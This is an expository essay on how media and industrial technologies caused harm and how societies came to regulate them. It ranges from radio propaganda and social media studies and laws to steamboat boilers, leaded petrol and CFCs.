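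Later in the 1930s, Germans in cities with better radio reception wrote more antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. Those cities also had more deportations of Jews before 1942, which mostly followed denunciations by local people. The response depended on what listeners already believed. Adena and colleagues found the strongest effect in cities whose inhabitants had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50. In cities that had a Jewish community at that time but no such attack, better reception went with fewer letters and deportations. The broadcasts also worked especially well in places where more people had voted for an extreme nationalist party in 1924. They seem to have changed people's minds in both directions, since only telling antisemites that nobody would punish them should not have reduced hostility anywhere.

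### Father Coughlin against Roosevelt

In a democracy, a speaker could build a mass audience without controlling the government. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest, bought time on a network of American radio stations and drew about 30 million listeners a week in the 1930s. He supported Franklin Roosevelt at first, but by 1936 he was calling the president "anti-God" and had helped found a party to run against him. By the end of the decade he was broadcasting antisemitism and sympathy for fascism.

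Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, found that Roosevelt won a smaller share of the vote in 1936 in places more exposed to Coughlin's radio broadcasts, especially where many Catholics lived. Wang calculated the signal each county would have received over flat ground and compared it with the signal that got past the hills. The difference was close to accidental and had no connection with how the counties had voted before. Exposure to stations that did not carry Coughlin had no such effect.

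An earlier version of the work, in the dissertation *Technology, Media, and Political Change* (Wang, 2020), estimates that Roosevelt lost 2.4 percentage points in 1936 for each standard deviation of Coughlin's signal strength, a typical difference between counties. Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states anyway. The loss was about 3 points in 1940 and again in 1944, when Coughlin was no longer broadcasting. Because the effect outlasted the broadcasts, it might have come from something else about those counties. However, it shrank sharply after Roosevelt died in 1945, as one would expect if Coughlin had turned people against Roosevelt in particular. Cities with one standard deviation more exposure in the late 1930s were also about 9 percentage points more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation.

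In the American Economic Association interview *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang gave Coughlin a persuasion rate of 28 percent, compared with about 11 percent for Fox News. The comparison somewhat overstates Coughlin's influence because he, like the German government in 1930, was persuading people to vote against someone, while the Fox figure is for gaining votes for a party.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

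From April to July 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised a genocide in which soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. A popular radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. It sometimes broadcast the names of people to kill and where to find them. An international tribunal later convicted the station's founders.

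*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compares Rwandan villages that could receive RTLM with nearby villages behind a ridge to estimate how much of the violence the station caused. Local courts later prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly as members of militias, and 432,000 for individual violence. A typical difference in reception between villages was associated with 12 to 13 percent more people taking part. A second station that did not call for genocide had no such effect, so radio reception alone was not the cause. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 percent of those prosecuted, to RTLM. The effect appeared stronger where fewer people could read.

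Many of these people may never have heard the broadcasts. About 22,000 of the 51,000 were in the militia category, and Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that 16,000 of those 22,000 took part because people in neighbouring villages had reception.

Others had already challenged the idea that radio drove the killing. The political scientist Scott Straus published the main case against it in 2007 and summarized it in a workshop paper, *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*. He points out that the killing was nationwide, but the station probably could not be heard everywhere. Most of the killing took place in April, but the most extreme surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards. Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. When he asked whether radio had led them to take part, about 85 percent of those who answered said no, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said that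 a local official or a group of armed men had recruited them in person.

Prisoners may lie, but blaming the radio would have given them an excuse, so their denials that it influenced them are more believable. The broadcast transcripts are weaker evidence, because only four of those Straus analysed definitely come from the worst month.

The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Straus concludes that radio had a "marginal but real" effect, mostly by encouraging the most violent men and showing who held power. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that other causes account for 90 percent of the perpetrators, and the spillovers he finds between villages are consistent with Straus's account of recruitment in person. A prisoner recruited by a neighbour could truthfully say that radio played no part, even if the neighbour had been listening to RTLM that morning.

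*Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning 2018) raises the more technical objection that the hills show where people could receive the station, not whether they listened. People in Zambia and Kenya often carried radios to the fields, and Danning suspects that Rwandans did the same. Rwandans certainly listened in bars, at work and in other people's houses, and one militia member spent his mornings on a shop roof with a radio to his ear before climbing down to tell others the news. If people without reception at home heard the station anyway, villages differed less in their exposure than the map suggests, which would be more likely to hide an effect than to create a false one. Danning's other points are harder to dismiss. A separate analysis of the same data by larger administrative areas found no significant link with the killing, and in Danning's own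 test, a village's reception did not help to predict how many people took part. Such tests could easily miss a true effect of 10 percent, but their results make the figure of 51,000 look less exact.

Radio can also help people act together without changing what they want. *War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020) studied Italy under Nazi occupation, where sunspots altered BBC reception from month to month. It found that the broadcasts helped the resistance coordinate attacks but did little to motivate the population over the longer term.

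### Who gained from being able to listen

Politicians also have reason to please people who can hear their promises. *Radio's Impact on Public Spending* (Strömberg, 2004) examined a major relief programme of the New Deal, Roosevelt's response to the Depression. Counties with many radio listeners received considerably more money, even after allowing for poverty and unemployment. The reason, according to an earlier version, *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending* (Strömberg, 1999), is that listeners are more likely to respond to a campaign promise and to notice who is responsible for a cut.

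Radio made government more responsive to those listeners. The benefit to the country as a whole was less clear, because families too poor to own a radio needed relief at least as badly.

Wang's dissertation documents a clearer benefit. In the early 1960s some stations in the American South broadcast to Black audiences, and hills again determined who could hear them. Where the signal was stronger, more Black citizens registered to vote and the NAACP, the leading civil rights organisation, was more likely to have a local chapter. As with Coughlin's broadcasts, people who listened became more likely to organise.

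Even a single speech could affect how people spent money. Pedemonte (2020), in *Fireside Chats*, found that after Roosevelt explained his new social policies on the radio in 1935, people in cities with more exposure to the talk spent more on durable goods. They may have felt less need to save for a disaster.

### Television, voting and social life

Most of the harm that researchers attribute to television comes from people giving up other activities to watch it. American cities got television in different years, partly because the government froze new licences from 1948 to 1952. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) used these differences in timing and found that television accounts for between a quarter and a half of the fall in American turnout since the 1950s. When television arrived, people read fewer newspapers, listened to less radio and knew less about politics. Turnout fell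 most in congressional elections held between presidential ones, which newspapers covered well but television mostly ignored.

The decline in voter turnout had puzzled political scientists, because Americans were becoming richer and better educated and many legal barriers to registration had gone. Television had been in American homes for half a century by the time Gentzkow's study appeared. Nobody could have designed a remedy before then, because nobody had firmly traced the decline to its cause.

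Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone* (2000) reported that Americans were joining fewer clubs, attending fewer meetings and seeing less of their friends. Putnam guessed that television and other electronic entertainment explained perhaps a quarter of the decline. Heavy viewers took part less, but people with few friends or commitments may watch more television for that reason. Putnam's best evidence came from only one town, in a Canadian valley that had no television reception until 1973. Psychologists studied its residents before television arrived and again two years later, and found that they had become less active in the community.

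Benjamin Olken's *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (2009) compares about 600 villages in Java, Indonesia, using differences in reception caused by mountains, as other studies had used Rwanda's hills. Where more channels came through, villagers took part in fewer social activities, including savings groups and local development work, and reported less trust in other people. Danning notes that Olken also had a survey showing that people with better reception spent more time watching and listening, a check missing from the Rwanda research.

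These results support Putnam's claim about social life but not the fear that self-government would suffer as social life declined. Olken found no difference in the discussions at village meetings or in how much money went missing from a road project. Villages may be able to monitor their officials with less club life than Putnam supposed, or the damage may take longer to appear.

In Italy, entertainment television seems to have affected elections without any political message. Silvio Berlusconi's commercial channels spread across the country in the early 1980s. They showed films, soap operas and quiz shows, but no national news until 1991. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compared towns that received the channels early with similar towns that received them a few years later. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party did about one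 percentage point better in the early towns, and the advantage lasted for five elections.

The extra votes for Berlusconi came mainly from the heaviest viewers of his television channels, the very young and the old. Older people had become attached to the channels and kept watching when they began to carry news that favoured him. People who had grown up watching the channels did worse on tests of reading and arithmetic as adults and were less active in civic life, and Durante and colleagues suggest that this made them easier to win over with simple slogans. The evidence for the effect on voting is solid, but the explanation for the young is less certain because it requires several steps between what they watched as children and how they voted as adults.

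### Who should control the transmitter?

Governments regulated broadcasting before anyone had measured its influence. In the United States the immediate problem was interference. In 1926 a federal court ruled that the government had no power to assign frequencies, and within months stations were moving to whichever ones they liked and drowning each other out. This was an externality, since each station spoiled reception for people listening to another. Congress responded in February 1927. The cultural lag was very short because listeners heard the damage every evening, the cause was obvious, and the larger stations wanted a remedy as much as their audience did.

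The Radio Act of 1927 required every station to have a licence, which a new commission would grant only if the station served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Act forbade the commission to censor programmes and required a station that gave time to one candidate to offer the same to the others. The Communications Act of 1934 kept these rules and made the Federal Communications Commission responsible for enforcing them, along with regulating the telephone and telegraph. Licensing stopped stations from interfering with one another's broadcasts, but Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that the government could have achieved this by selling rights to frequencies, without judging whether a station served the public.

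The laws did much less about one-sided persuasion. Coughlin was not a candidate, so the equal-time rule did not apply to him, and for years any station could sell him an hour. The National Association of Broadcasters, the stations' trade body, did not act against him until 1939, after he had been attacking Roosevelt for several years. Wang's results suggest that many of his listeners did not change their minds when he went off the air.

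Britain tried to keep radio free of both American-style commercialism and direct control by ministers. In 1927 the British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) received a royal charter, an income from licence fees and a broadcasting monopoly. This kept advertisers out, but independence from the government was harder to secure. During the General Strike of 1926, when the BBC was still a private company, it avoided a government takeover partly by keeping the leader of the Labour opposition off the air. Nobody can say whether the BBC protected Britain from a broadcaster like Coughlin, because the whole country had the same service and there was no region without it to compare.

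Norway provides better evidence of what public broadcasting can do. Television reached its towns at different times in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly because of geography, and the only channel was public. *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* (2016) found that state television could increase political participation, the opposite of Gentzkow's result for the United States. The two countries differed in much more than channel ownership, so ownership may not fully explain the contrast. Even so, the Norwegian result shows that television does not inevitably lower turnout.

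Before 1933, German governments used radio to hold back the Nazis, apparently with some success. In the second half of 1932 they also put the regional broadcasting companies under the Ministry of the Interior and ordered a daily hour for ministers to speak. Hitler inherited this system a few months later, and the controls meant to protect the republic made it easier for his government to take over radio.

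After 1945 the Western Allies set up separate regional broadcasters so that no future government could take over German radio in this way. The West German constitution left broadcasting to the states, and councils with members from political parties, churches, trade unions and other groups supervised each broadcaster. Regional companies alone had not protected radio in the Weimar Republic, but the federal government now had no legal power to merge them.

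Chancellor Konrad Adenauer tested this arrangement by founding a national television company under federal control. In 1961 the Constitutional Court ruled that he had no right to do so, and that neither the state nor any single group in society may dominate broadcasting. Political parties gained influence less openly, through the broadcasters' councils, and in 2014 the court ordered ZDF, a national broadcaster, to limit politicians and officials to a third of the seats. The arrangement therefore stopped a chancellor who was willing to obey a court, but West Germany never had to test it against a government that, like Hitler's, was unwilling to.

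## Is society absorbing the harms of social media?

Social media are websites and apps where people post material for one another and software usually chooses what each user sees next. Unlike broadcasting, they let almost anyone reach an audience and can show each user different things. The share of American adults who use social media rose from 5 percent in 2005 to 79 percent in 2019, according to the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression*.

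Society has begun to absorb the harms of social media but is far from finished. Some users have been harmed, and parents, doctors and legislators have noticed. Researchers still disagree about how much of young people's distress comes from the platforms. Governments and courts have acted anyway, but enforcement has barely started.

### Facebook arrives on campus

The best evidence that social media can damage mental health comes from Facebook's first two years. Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004 and spread to other American colleges in stages before opening to the general public in 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) treats this staged rollout as a natural experiment. It uses a long-running survey of students' health to compare the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that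 did not yet have it.

Students' mental health got worse when Facebook arrived at their colleges. On an index of survey answers, it fell by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the usual effect of losing a job. Press releases differ on how much specific conditions increased. *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health* (Todesco, 2022) gives 9 percent for depression and 12 percent for generalized anxiety disorder, while others give 7 and 20 percent, so the index is the safer figure. More students also reported that poor mental health was hurting their academic work. The likely cause was that students compared themselves unfavourably with other people. The effect was larger among those who had more reason to feel left out, such as students living off campus.

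Facebook went to selective colleges first, where mental health might have been changing at a different rate anyway. The blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) adds that Facebook had no content feed and no general photo sharing in those years. The finding shows that an online network can harm the people around it, but it is a poor guide to how much harm TikTok or Instagram does today.

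### Paying people to leave

Other economists have tested what happens when people quit. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users and asked how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They then paid a random selection of those who would accept less than $102 to do so. The people who left gained about an hour a day and became slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news, and their opinions on political issues were less polarised. After the experiment, they used Facebook about 23 percent less than the control group.

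A much larger set of experiments took place around the 2020 presidential election, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave outside academics access to its users and data. In one, about 35,000 people agreed to deactivate Facebook or Instagram, some for the six weeks before the vote and the rest for one week. The longer break had little or no effect on how people felt about the other party, on their views of the issues or on whether they voted. It improved their mood slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

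Other teams in the project left people on the platforms and changed what they saw. One showed users the newest posts first instead of letting an algorithm rank them. Another cut by about a third the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources. Neither change measurably affected users' political attitudes over about three months. Critics later pointed out that Meta had adjusted its ordinary feed in November 2020 to show less untrustworthy news, so the ranking experiment may have compared the newest-first feed with one that had less untrustworthy news than usual. That objection does not apply in the same way to the study of people who left the platforms.

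These results conflict less than they appear to, because an effect on mood need not imply an effect on political opinion, and because few Americans were still making up their minds about Donald Trump in the autumn of 2020. The only direct conflict is between the two deactivation experiments' findings on issue opinions, where the later experiment deserves more weight because it was far larger.

The studies also made different comparisons. When Facebook came to a college, it affected everyone there, including students who never joined. Someone who deactivates an account alone still has the same friends, newspapers and politicians, all shaped by social media. If the platforms have made a whole country angrier, paying individuals to leave for six weeks will not reveal it, because they and the control group still live in that country.

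A small average effect can also be consistent with serious harm to a few users. If one user in twenty became worse off by 1.2 standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average effect would be 0.06 standard deviations. The experiments do not show that the harm is concentrated in this way, but a small average does not rule it out.

### How much of the harm is real?

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in anxiety and depression among teenagers. Sceptics think this goes well beyond the evidence. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of some 355,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. Unhappiness may also lead teenagers to spend more time online. Hannah Jarman, an Australian researcher quoted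 in The Queenslander's *‘I went from 15 to 53’* (2026), accepts that social media expose children to harms but thinks it is very difficult to prove that the platforms themselves are harmful.

The sceptics are right about the surveys, but their objection is weaker against the campus study and the deactivation experiments, which did not depend on who chose to spend more time online. The people in those studies were college students and adults, while most of the new laws are meant to protect children. Legislators have had to extrapolate from these older users to children, and nobody knows whether a 13-year-old is more easily hurt than a 20-year-old or just uses different apps.

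### The collective trap

Economists usually take people's willingness to pay for a product as evidence that it benefits them. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues argue that this inference fails when staying away from a popular product is itself unpleasant. They asked American college students to put a price on quitting TikTok or Instagram, first alone and then together with other students, and used real payments to encourage honest answers.

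A summary of the 2023 version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* gives these averages:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user wanted for quitting while others stayed | $59 | $47 |
| Amount a user would pay for everyone to quit, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
| Active users worse off because the platform exists | 64% | 48% |

A typical TikTok user is $59 worse off after quitting alone and $28 better off if everyone quits. The user is off TikTok in both cases, so other people's use costs a non-user the difference, $87. For Instagram, the figure is $57. This is an externality because each student who stays makes leaving worse for the others, and no student takes that harm into account when deciding whether to stay.

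The usual method would count the $59 as a benefit of TikTok, although much of it reflects students' wish to avoid a harm that TikTok's popularity creates. Once Bursztyn and colleagues include the harm to non-users, they estimate that both platforms leave students worse off overall. In principle, the students could agree to leave together, the kind of bargain Coase described, but there are too many of them to arrange it.

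The exact numbers are less certain than the pattern. *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a blog post about the 2024 version, gives the shares of users who are worse off as 60 and 46 percent. The participants were all students, and they were putting a price on a short break shared with their fellow students, not on the permanent end of a platform. Some may also have liked the idea of a world without TikTok more than they would have liked living in it. Still, as Brookings (2026) notes, almost all users would pay for access as things stand, so they are not people who already dislike the apps and are about to leave.

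### Australia's minimum age

If people are trapped because everyone else is on a platform, a rule that removes a whole age group at once might free them. Australia was the first country to try this. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. When the law took effect, the maximum fine for companies that failed to do so was A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty.

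eSafety, the country's online regulator, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again about three months later. *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. The share who had recently used such a platform, with or without their own account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. Most children noticed little or no change in their well-being or offline activities.

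Children kept their accounts mainly because many platforms had not checked their ages. Among children who still had accounts, 50.2 percent said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2 percent said it had guessed their age wrong. Others got around the checks. One 15-year-old told a reporter that she had recovered her Instagram account by scanning her mother's ID.

In *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) followed 408 adolescents over the same months. More than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. To isolate the law's effect, they compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16, who should otherwise be much alike, and detected no difference in use.

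This result is weaker evidence that the law failed than it sounds. The sample was sized to detect a gap of about 45 percentage points in daily use, so the study could easily have missed a smaller one. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80 to 89 percent among those over 16, but these simple comparisons cannot show that the law was responsible. The method would also miss any benefit that spread to teenagers above the age limit. If a 15-year-old leaves Snapchat and a 16-year-old friend then finds it less important, both use it less and the gap between them stays small.

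The regulator's survey contains a hint of such a change. The share of children who agreed that those without social media were "missing out" fell from 43.3 to 36.3 percent, and fewer parents felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed. Both shifts are what we would expect if the trap were loosening, but most children were still online, so they may reflect publicity about the law more than any real change in their friends' habits. Among all parents surveyed, the share who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent.

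Enforcement is at an early stage. To win a penalty for breaking the age rule, the regulator must prove in court that a platform failed to take reasonable steps. eSafety (2026) says this involves examining what steps were available, how well they worked and what they cost. The regulator is investigating Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. In December 2026, a year after the law took effect, it announced the first fine, A$364,000 for TikTok, for allegedly withholding documents rather than for letting children in. Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-age accounts. According to CNA's *Australia's social media ban turns one, but most teens are still online* (2026), the government accuses the large platforms of complying slowly to put other countries off.

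### Lawsuits in America, design rules in Europe

In the United States, individual users have sued social media companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects internet companies from liability for what other people post, so the plaintiffs' lawyers have instead challenged design features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted as a child. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial. In June the judge refused to grant a new trial, and in July Meta and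 YouTube appealed.

The verdict could influence thousands of similar pending suits. But the jury considered only one woman's history, so its verdict does not settle what social media do to young people in general. Each injured person has to sue and prove fault, as injured workers did before workmen's compensation. Meta and YouTube can afford a $6 million judgment, but not thousands of them.

The European Union has targeted the same design features through regulation. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and allows fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide sales. In July 2026 the European Commission preliminarily concluded that Instagram and Facebook were breaking the law through "addictive" design. It wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so that a page never ends. Stanciuc (2026),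 in *EU*, puts the possible fine at up to $12 billion. In November the EU also told TikTok to change its main feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

### Speech and privacy

Age limits also restrict what people may read and say, and one has already failed for that reason. France passed a ban for under-15s that was due to start in January 2027. Opposition deputies referred it to the Constitutional Council, which struck it down on 14 August 2026 in *Décision n° 2026-911 DC*. The Council held that the ban's limits on free expression were not appropriate, necessary or proportionate. It objected in particular that the law treated different kinds of online service alike and ignored a child's exact age, maturity and family situation. Collings (2026) welcomes the ruling on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights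 group, in *French Top Court Gets It Right, Strikes Down Social Media Ban*.

Australia's High Court heard similar arguments in November. A rights group, the Digital Freedom Project, says the ban violates the freedom of political communication implied in the constitution, and the discussion site Reddit also raises privacy. *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (ABC News, 2026) quotes one teenager's mother, who said she was afraid of what social media could do but thought a ban would leave young people ignorant of its dangers. The communications minister, Anika Wells, replied that the law defends a child's right to be free from harm.

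The privacy objection is hard to escape, because a platform cannot find out who is under 16 without also checking people who are older. Looser checks are less intrusive, but they let children through, as Australia has found. The weak results so far therefore support opposite conclusions. The AVP Association, which represents companies that sell age checks, argues that platforms barely switched them on and that the law has not had a proper test. A civil libertarian can answer that a proper test would require much more intrusive checks on everyone.

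Rules about design avoid some of this conflict, since turning off autoplay does not require users to prove who they are. Australia's parliament also passed rules of this kind at the end of 2026, as part of a "digital duty of care". From November 2027 online services will have to shield children from content that glorifies extremism, crime or eating disorders, and let users turn off feeds chosen by an algorithm. Jarman prefers this to the age limit. The opposition coalition raised concerns about free speech over this law as well. A switch that each user controls also does little about a collective trap, and two of the teenagers who had got past the age checks said they would probably leave the algorithm on.

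## How were the physical harms of industrial technologies brought under control?

The United States took 35 years from the first serious warning to pass an effective law on steamboat boilers, and 63 years to order most of the lead out of petrol. It took this long even though investigators can examine a burst boiler or measure the lead in a child's blood, which should make physical harms easier to control than the harms of social media. Governments agreed to limit CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, after only 13 years, although the gases are invisible and few people had noticed any harm. Much of the difference came from how long it took to settle the facts.

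### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats began running on the Ohio and Mississippi rivers in the 1810s. Most western boats used high-pressure engines, which were light, cheap and powerful enough to push a boat upstream. A boiler could burst if the crew let the pressure rise too far or if rust or overheating had weakened its iron plates. The steam and wreckage could kill dozens of people at once.

The first deadly steamboat boiler explosion on the western rivers happened in 1816. The next year, Philadelphia's city councils asked a group of engineers how to make boilers safer. The engineers recommended testing each boiler every month at twice its working pressure and locking the safety valve in a box so that crews could not weigh it down. The councils decided that the matter was beyond a city's powers and referred it to the state legislature, which did nothing.

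Steamboat owners opposed regulation, and many in Congress doubted that the Constitution let them interfere with private property, as *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) recounts. Experts also disagreed about why boilers exploded, and each theory implied a different rule. Some blamed careless engineers, and others thought that water touching red-hot iron turned into an explosive gas.

The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for science and engineering, settled much of this argument with experiments partly funded by the US Treasury. Its investigators found no support for the gas theory and showed that a gradual rise in pressure was enough to burst a boiler violently. They also found that the taps crews used to check the water level often gave false readings. The Institute reported in 1836 and proposed a law.

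On 25 April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. By the best estimate in Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the boat carried more than 300 passengers, of whom 117 survived. Ten weeks later the U.S. Congress passed its first steamboat safety act. The act told federal judges to appoint inspectors with no financial interest in making engines or boilers, but it did not define a safe boiler or require a pressure test, and the owner paid the inspector a fee for each inspection. According to the encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress acted again in 1852.

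The act of 1852 required annual pressure tests, set a maximum working pressure, and made engineers and pilots obtain licences. The U.S. Congress also denied sailing papers to any passenger steamboat that did not comply. Stein (1992), in *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*, describes a new hierarchy with nine supervising inspectors, so safety no longer depended on inspectors chosen by local judges.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of explosions, deaths and river traffic, found that the 1852 act sharply reduced explosions at first, while the 1838 act did not. It also found that boilers had been getting steadily safer per passenger-mile from the beginning. Both findings can be true because traffic was growing so fast. If traffic triples while the risk per mile halves, deaths still rise by 50 percent. Owners had some reason to improve their boilers without a law,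 because an owner whose boiler burst also lost the boat. The study suggests that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. This is plausible, since owners could use the Institute's findings without waiting for an inspector.

By 1848 explosions on American steamboats had killed more than 2,500 people. The stronger act did not end the deaths either. In April 1865 the *Sultana* was carrying more than 2,000 people, though it was meant for 376, and had a hastily patched boiler. It exploded on the Mississippi, killing at least 1,100 of those aboard.

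Federal steamboat law did not cover boilers in factories. In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. The state wrote detailed boiler rules two years later, and other states began to write different ones, which was a nuisance for manufacturers who sold across the country. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers produced a common code in 1914, and states and cities gradually made it law.

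The code turned the old argument about safe pressure into a calculation:

Maximum pressure = (S × t × E) ÷ (R × F)

Here S is the strength of the steel, t the thickness of the plate, E the strength of the riveted seam as a fraction of the plate's, R the boiler's inside radius, and F a safety factor, which was 5 for a new boiler. A boiler with a radius of 21 inches might be made of quarter-inch steel that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, with seams 80 percent as strong as the plate. Its limit would be 11,000 ÷ 105, or about 105 pounds per square inch. A boiler twice as wide, built from the same plate, would have half that limit. An inspector could now reject a boiler before it failed, and two inspectors would get the same answer.

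### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped knocking, a fault in which petrol ignites too early in the engine. Lead was a well-known poison. In October 1922, before the fuel went on sale, a chemist at the US Public Health Service warned that exhaust would leave lead dust along busy streets.

Two years later, five workers died after making the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey, and more than 30 others went to hospital. Some of the five hallucinated before they died. Several cities and states banned the fuel. Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters to try to show it was safe, although he had recently taken time off to recover from lead poisoning.

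The Surgeon General, head of the Public Health Service, called a conference in May 1925, and the manufacturer suspended sales of leaded petrol. Industry speakers argued that the country needed the fuel and that careful handling would protect the workers. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, was more worried about the public. He predicted that the poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly every car would be using leaded petrol before anyone noticed.

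A committee of experts then examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, over about seven months. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure and heavier traffic might change that conclusion, and asked for further research at public expense. Sales resumed in 1926, but the publicly funded research was never done. For the next four decades, most of the research on leaded petrol came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the companies that made and sold the additive. Kehoe held that lead was a natural part of the body and did no harm below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood.

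In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this view. Kehoe had treated the lead in ordinary people's bodies, including those of his comparison groups, as normal. Patterson argued that industry had contaminated the whole population, so the supposedly normal level was perhaps a hundred times the natural one. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. Needleman later co-wrote the chapter on leaded petrol in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, so that account comes from one side of the dispute, though later research has largely supported it.

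American regulators had a second reason to act, because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet limits on other pollutants. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol and set limits on lead in the rest. National blood tests, which nobody had planned as a check on these rules, showed that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the amount of lead in petrol. In 1985 the agency ordered a cut of about 90 percent in the lead allowed in leaded petrol. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and in July 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

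McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated the harm caused by this delay. They used national surveys that had measured lead in Americans' blood since 1976. For people who were small children before then, they inferred blood lead levels from how much leaded petrol the country was using at the time. They then used earlier estimates of how many IQ points a child loses at each level, and multiplied the loss by the number of people in each age group.

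Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824,097,690 IQ points as a result, or about 2.6 points each. More than 170 million of them had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre as young children. This was the official threshold for harmful exposure at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Half of U.S. adults were exposed to harmful lead levels as kids* (2022). It is one-sixteenth of the level Kehoe considered safe.

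The total is given to nine digits, but it is much less certain than that. Blood tests pick up lead from paint and water pipes as well as from petrol, so leaded petrol caused only part of the loss. The figures for older people depend on assuming that blood lead rose and fell with the use of leaded petrol before 1976 as it did afterwards. The IQ estimates come from observational studies of children, which cannot adjust perfectly for family background.

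A loss of 2.6 IQ points is too small to notice in one person but matters across a population. On a standard scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3 percent of people score below 70. If everyone lost 2.6 points, about 3.4 percent would, an increase of almost half. The damage can also last. Aaron Reuben told Duke University that lead exposure does not heal the way an injury can, and that researchers are still trying to understand its effects later in life.

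### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as refrigerants in 1928. CFCs replaced gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when a refrigerator leaked. They were neither poisonous nor flammable, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foams.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out that this stability was dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, a molecule of three oxygen atoms, and forms chlorine monoxide. A loose oxygen atom then reacts with the chlorine monoxide and frees the chlorine to attack again:

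Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine survives each cycle, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more of the sun's ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops.

CFC manufacturers replied that this was an unproven theory. DuPont, the largest, promised to stop production if reliable evidence showed that CFCs were a danger to health. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, after many customers had already switched to other products. The threat then seemed to shrink as understanding of the chemistry improved. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences forecast that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its forecast to between 2 and 4 percent.

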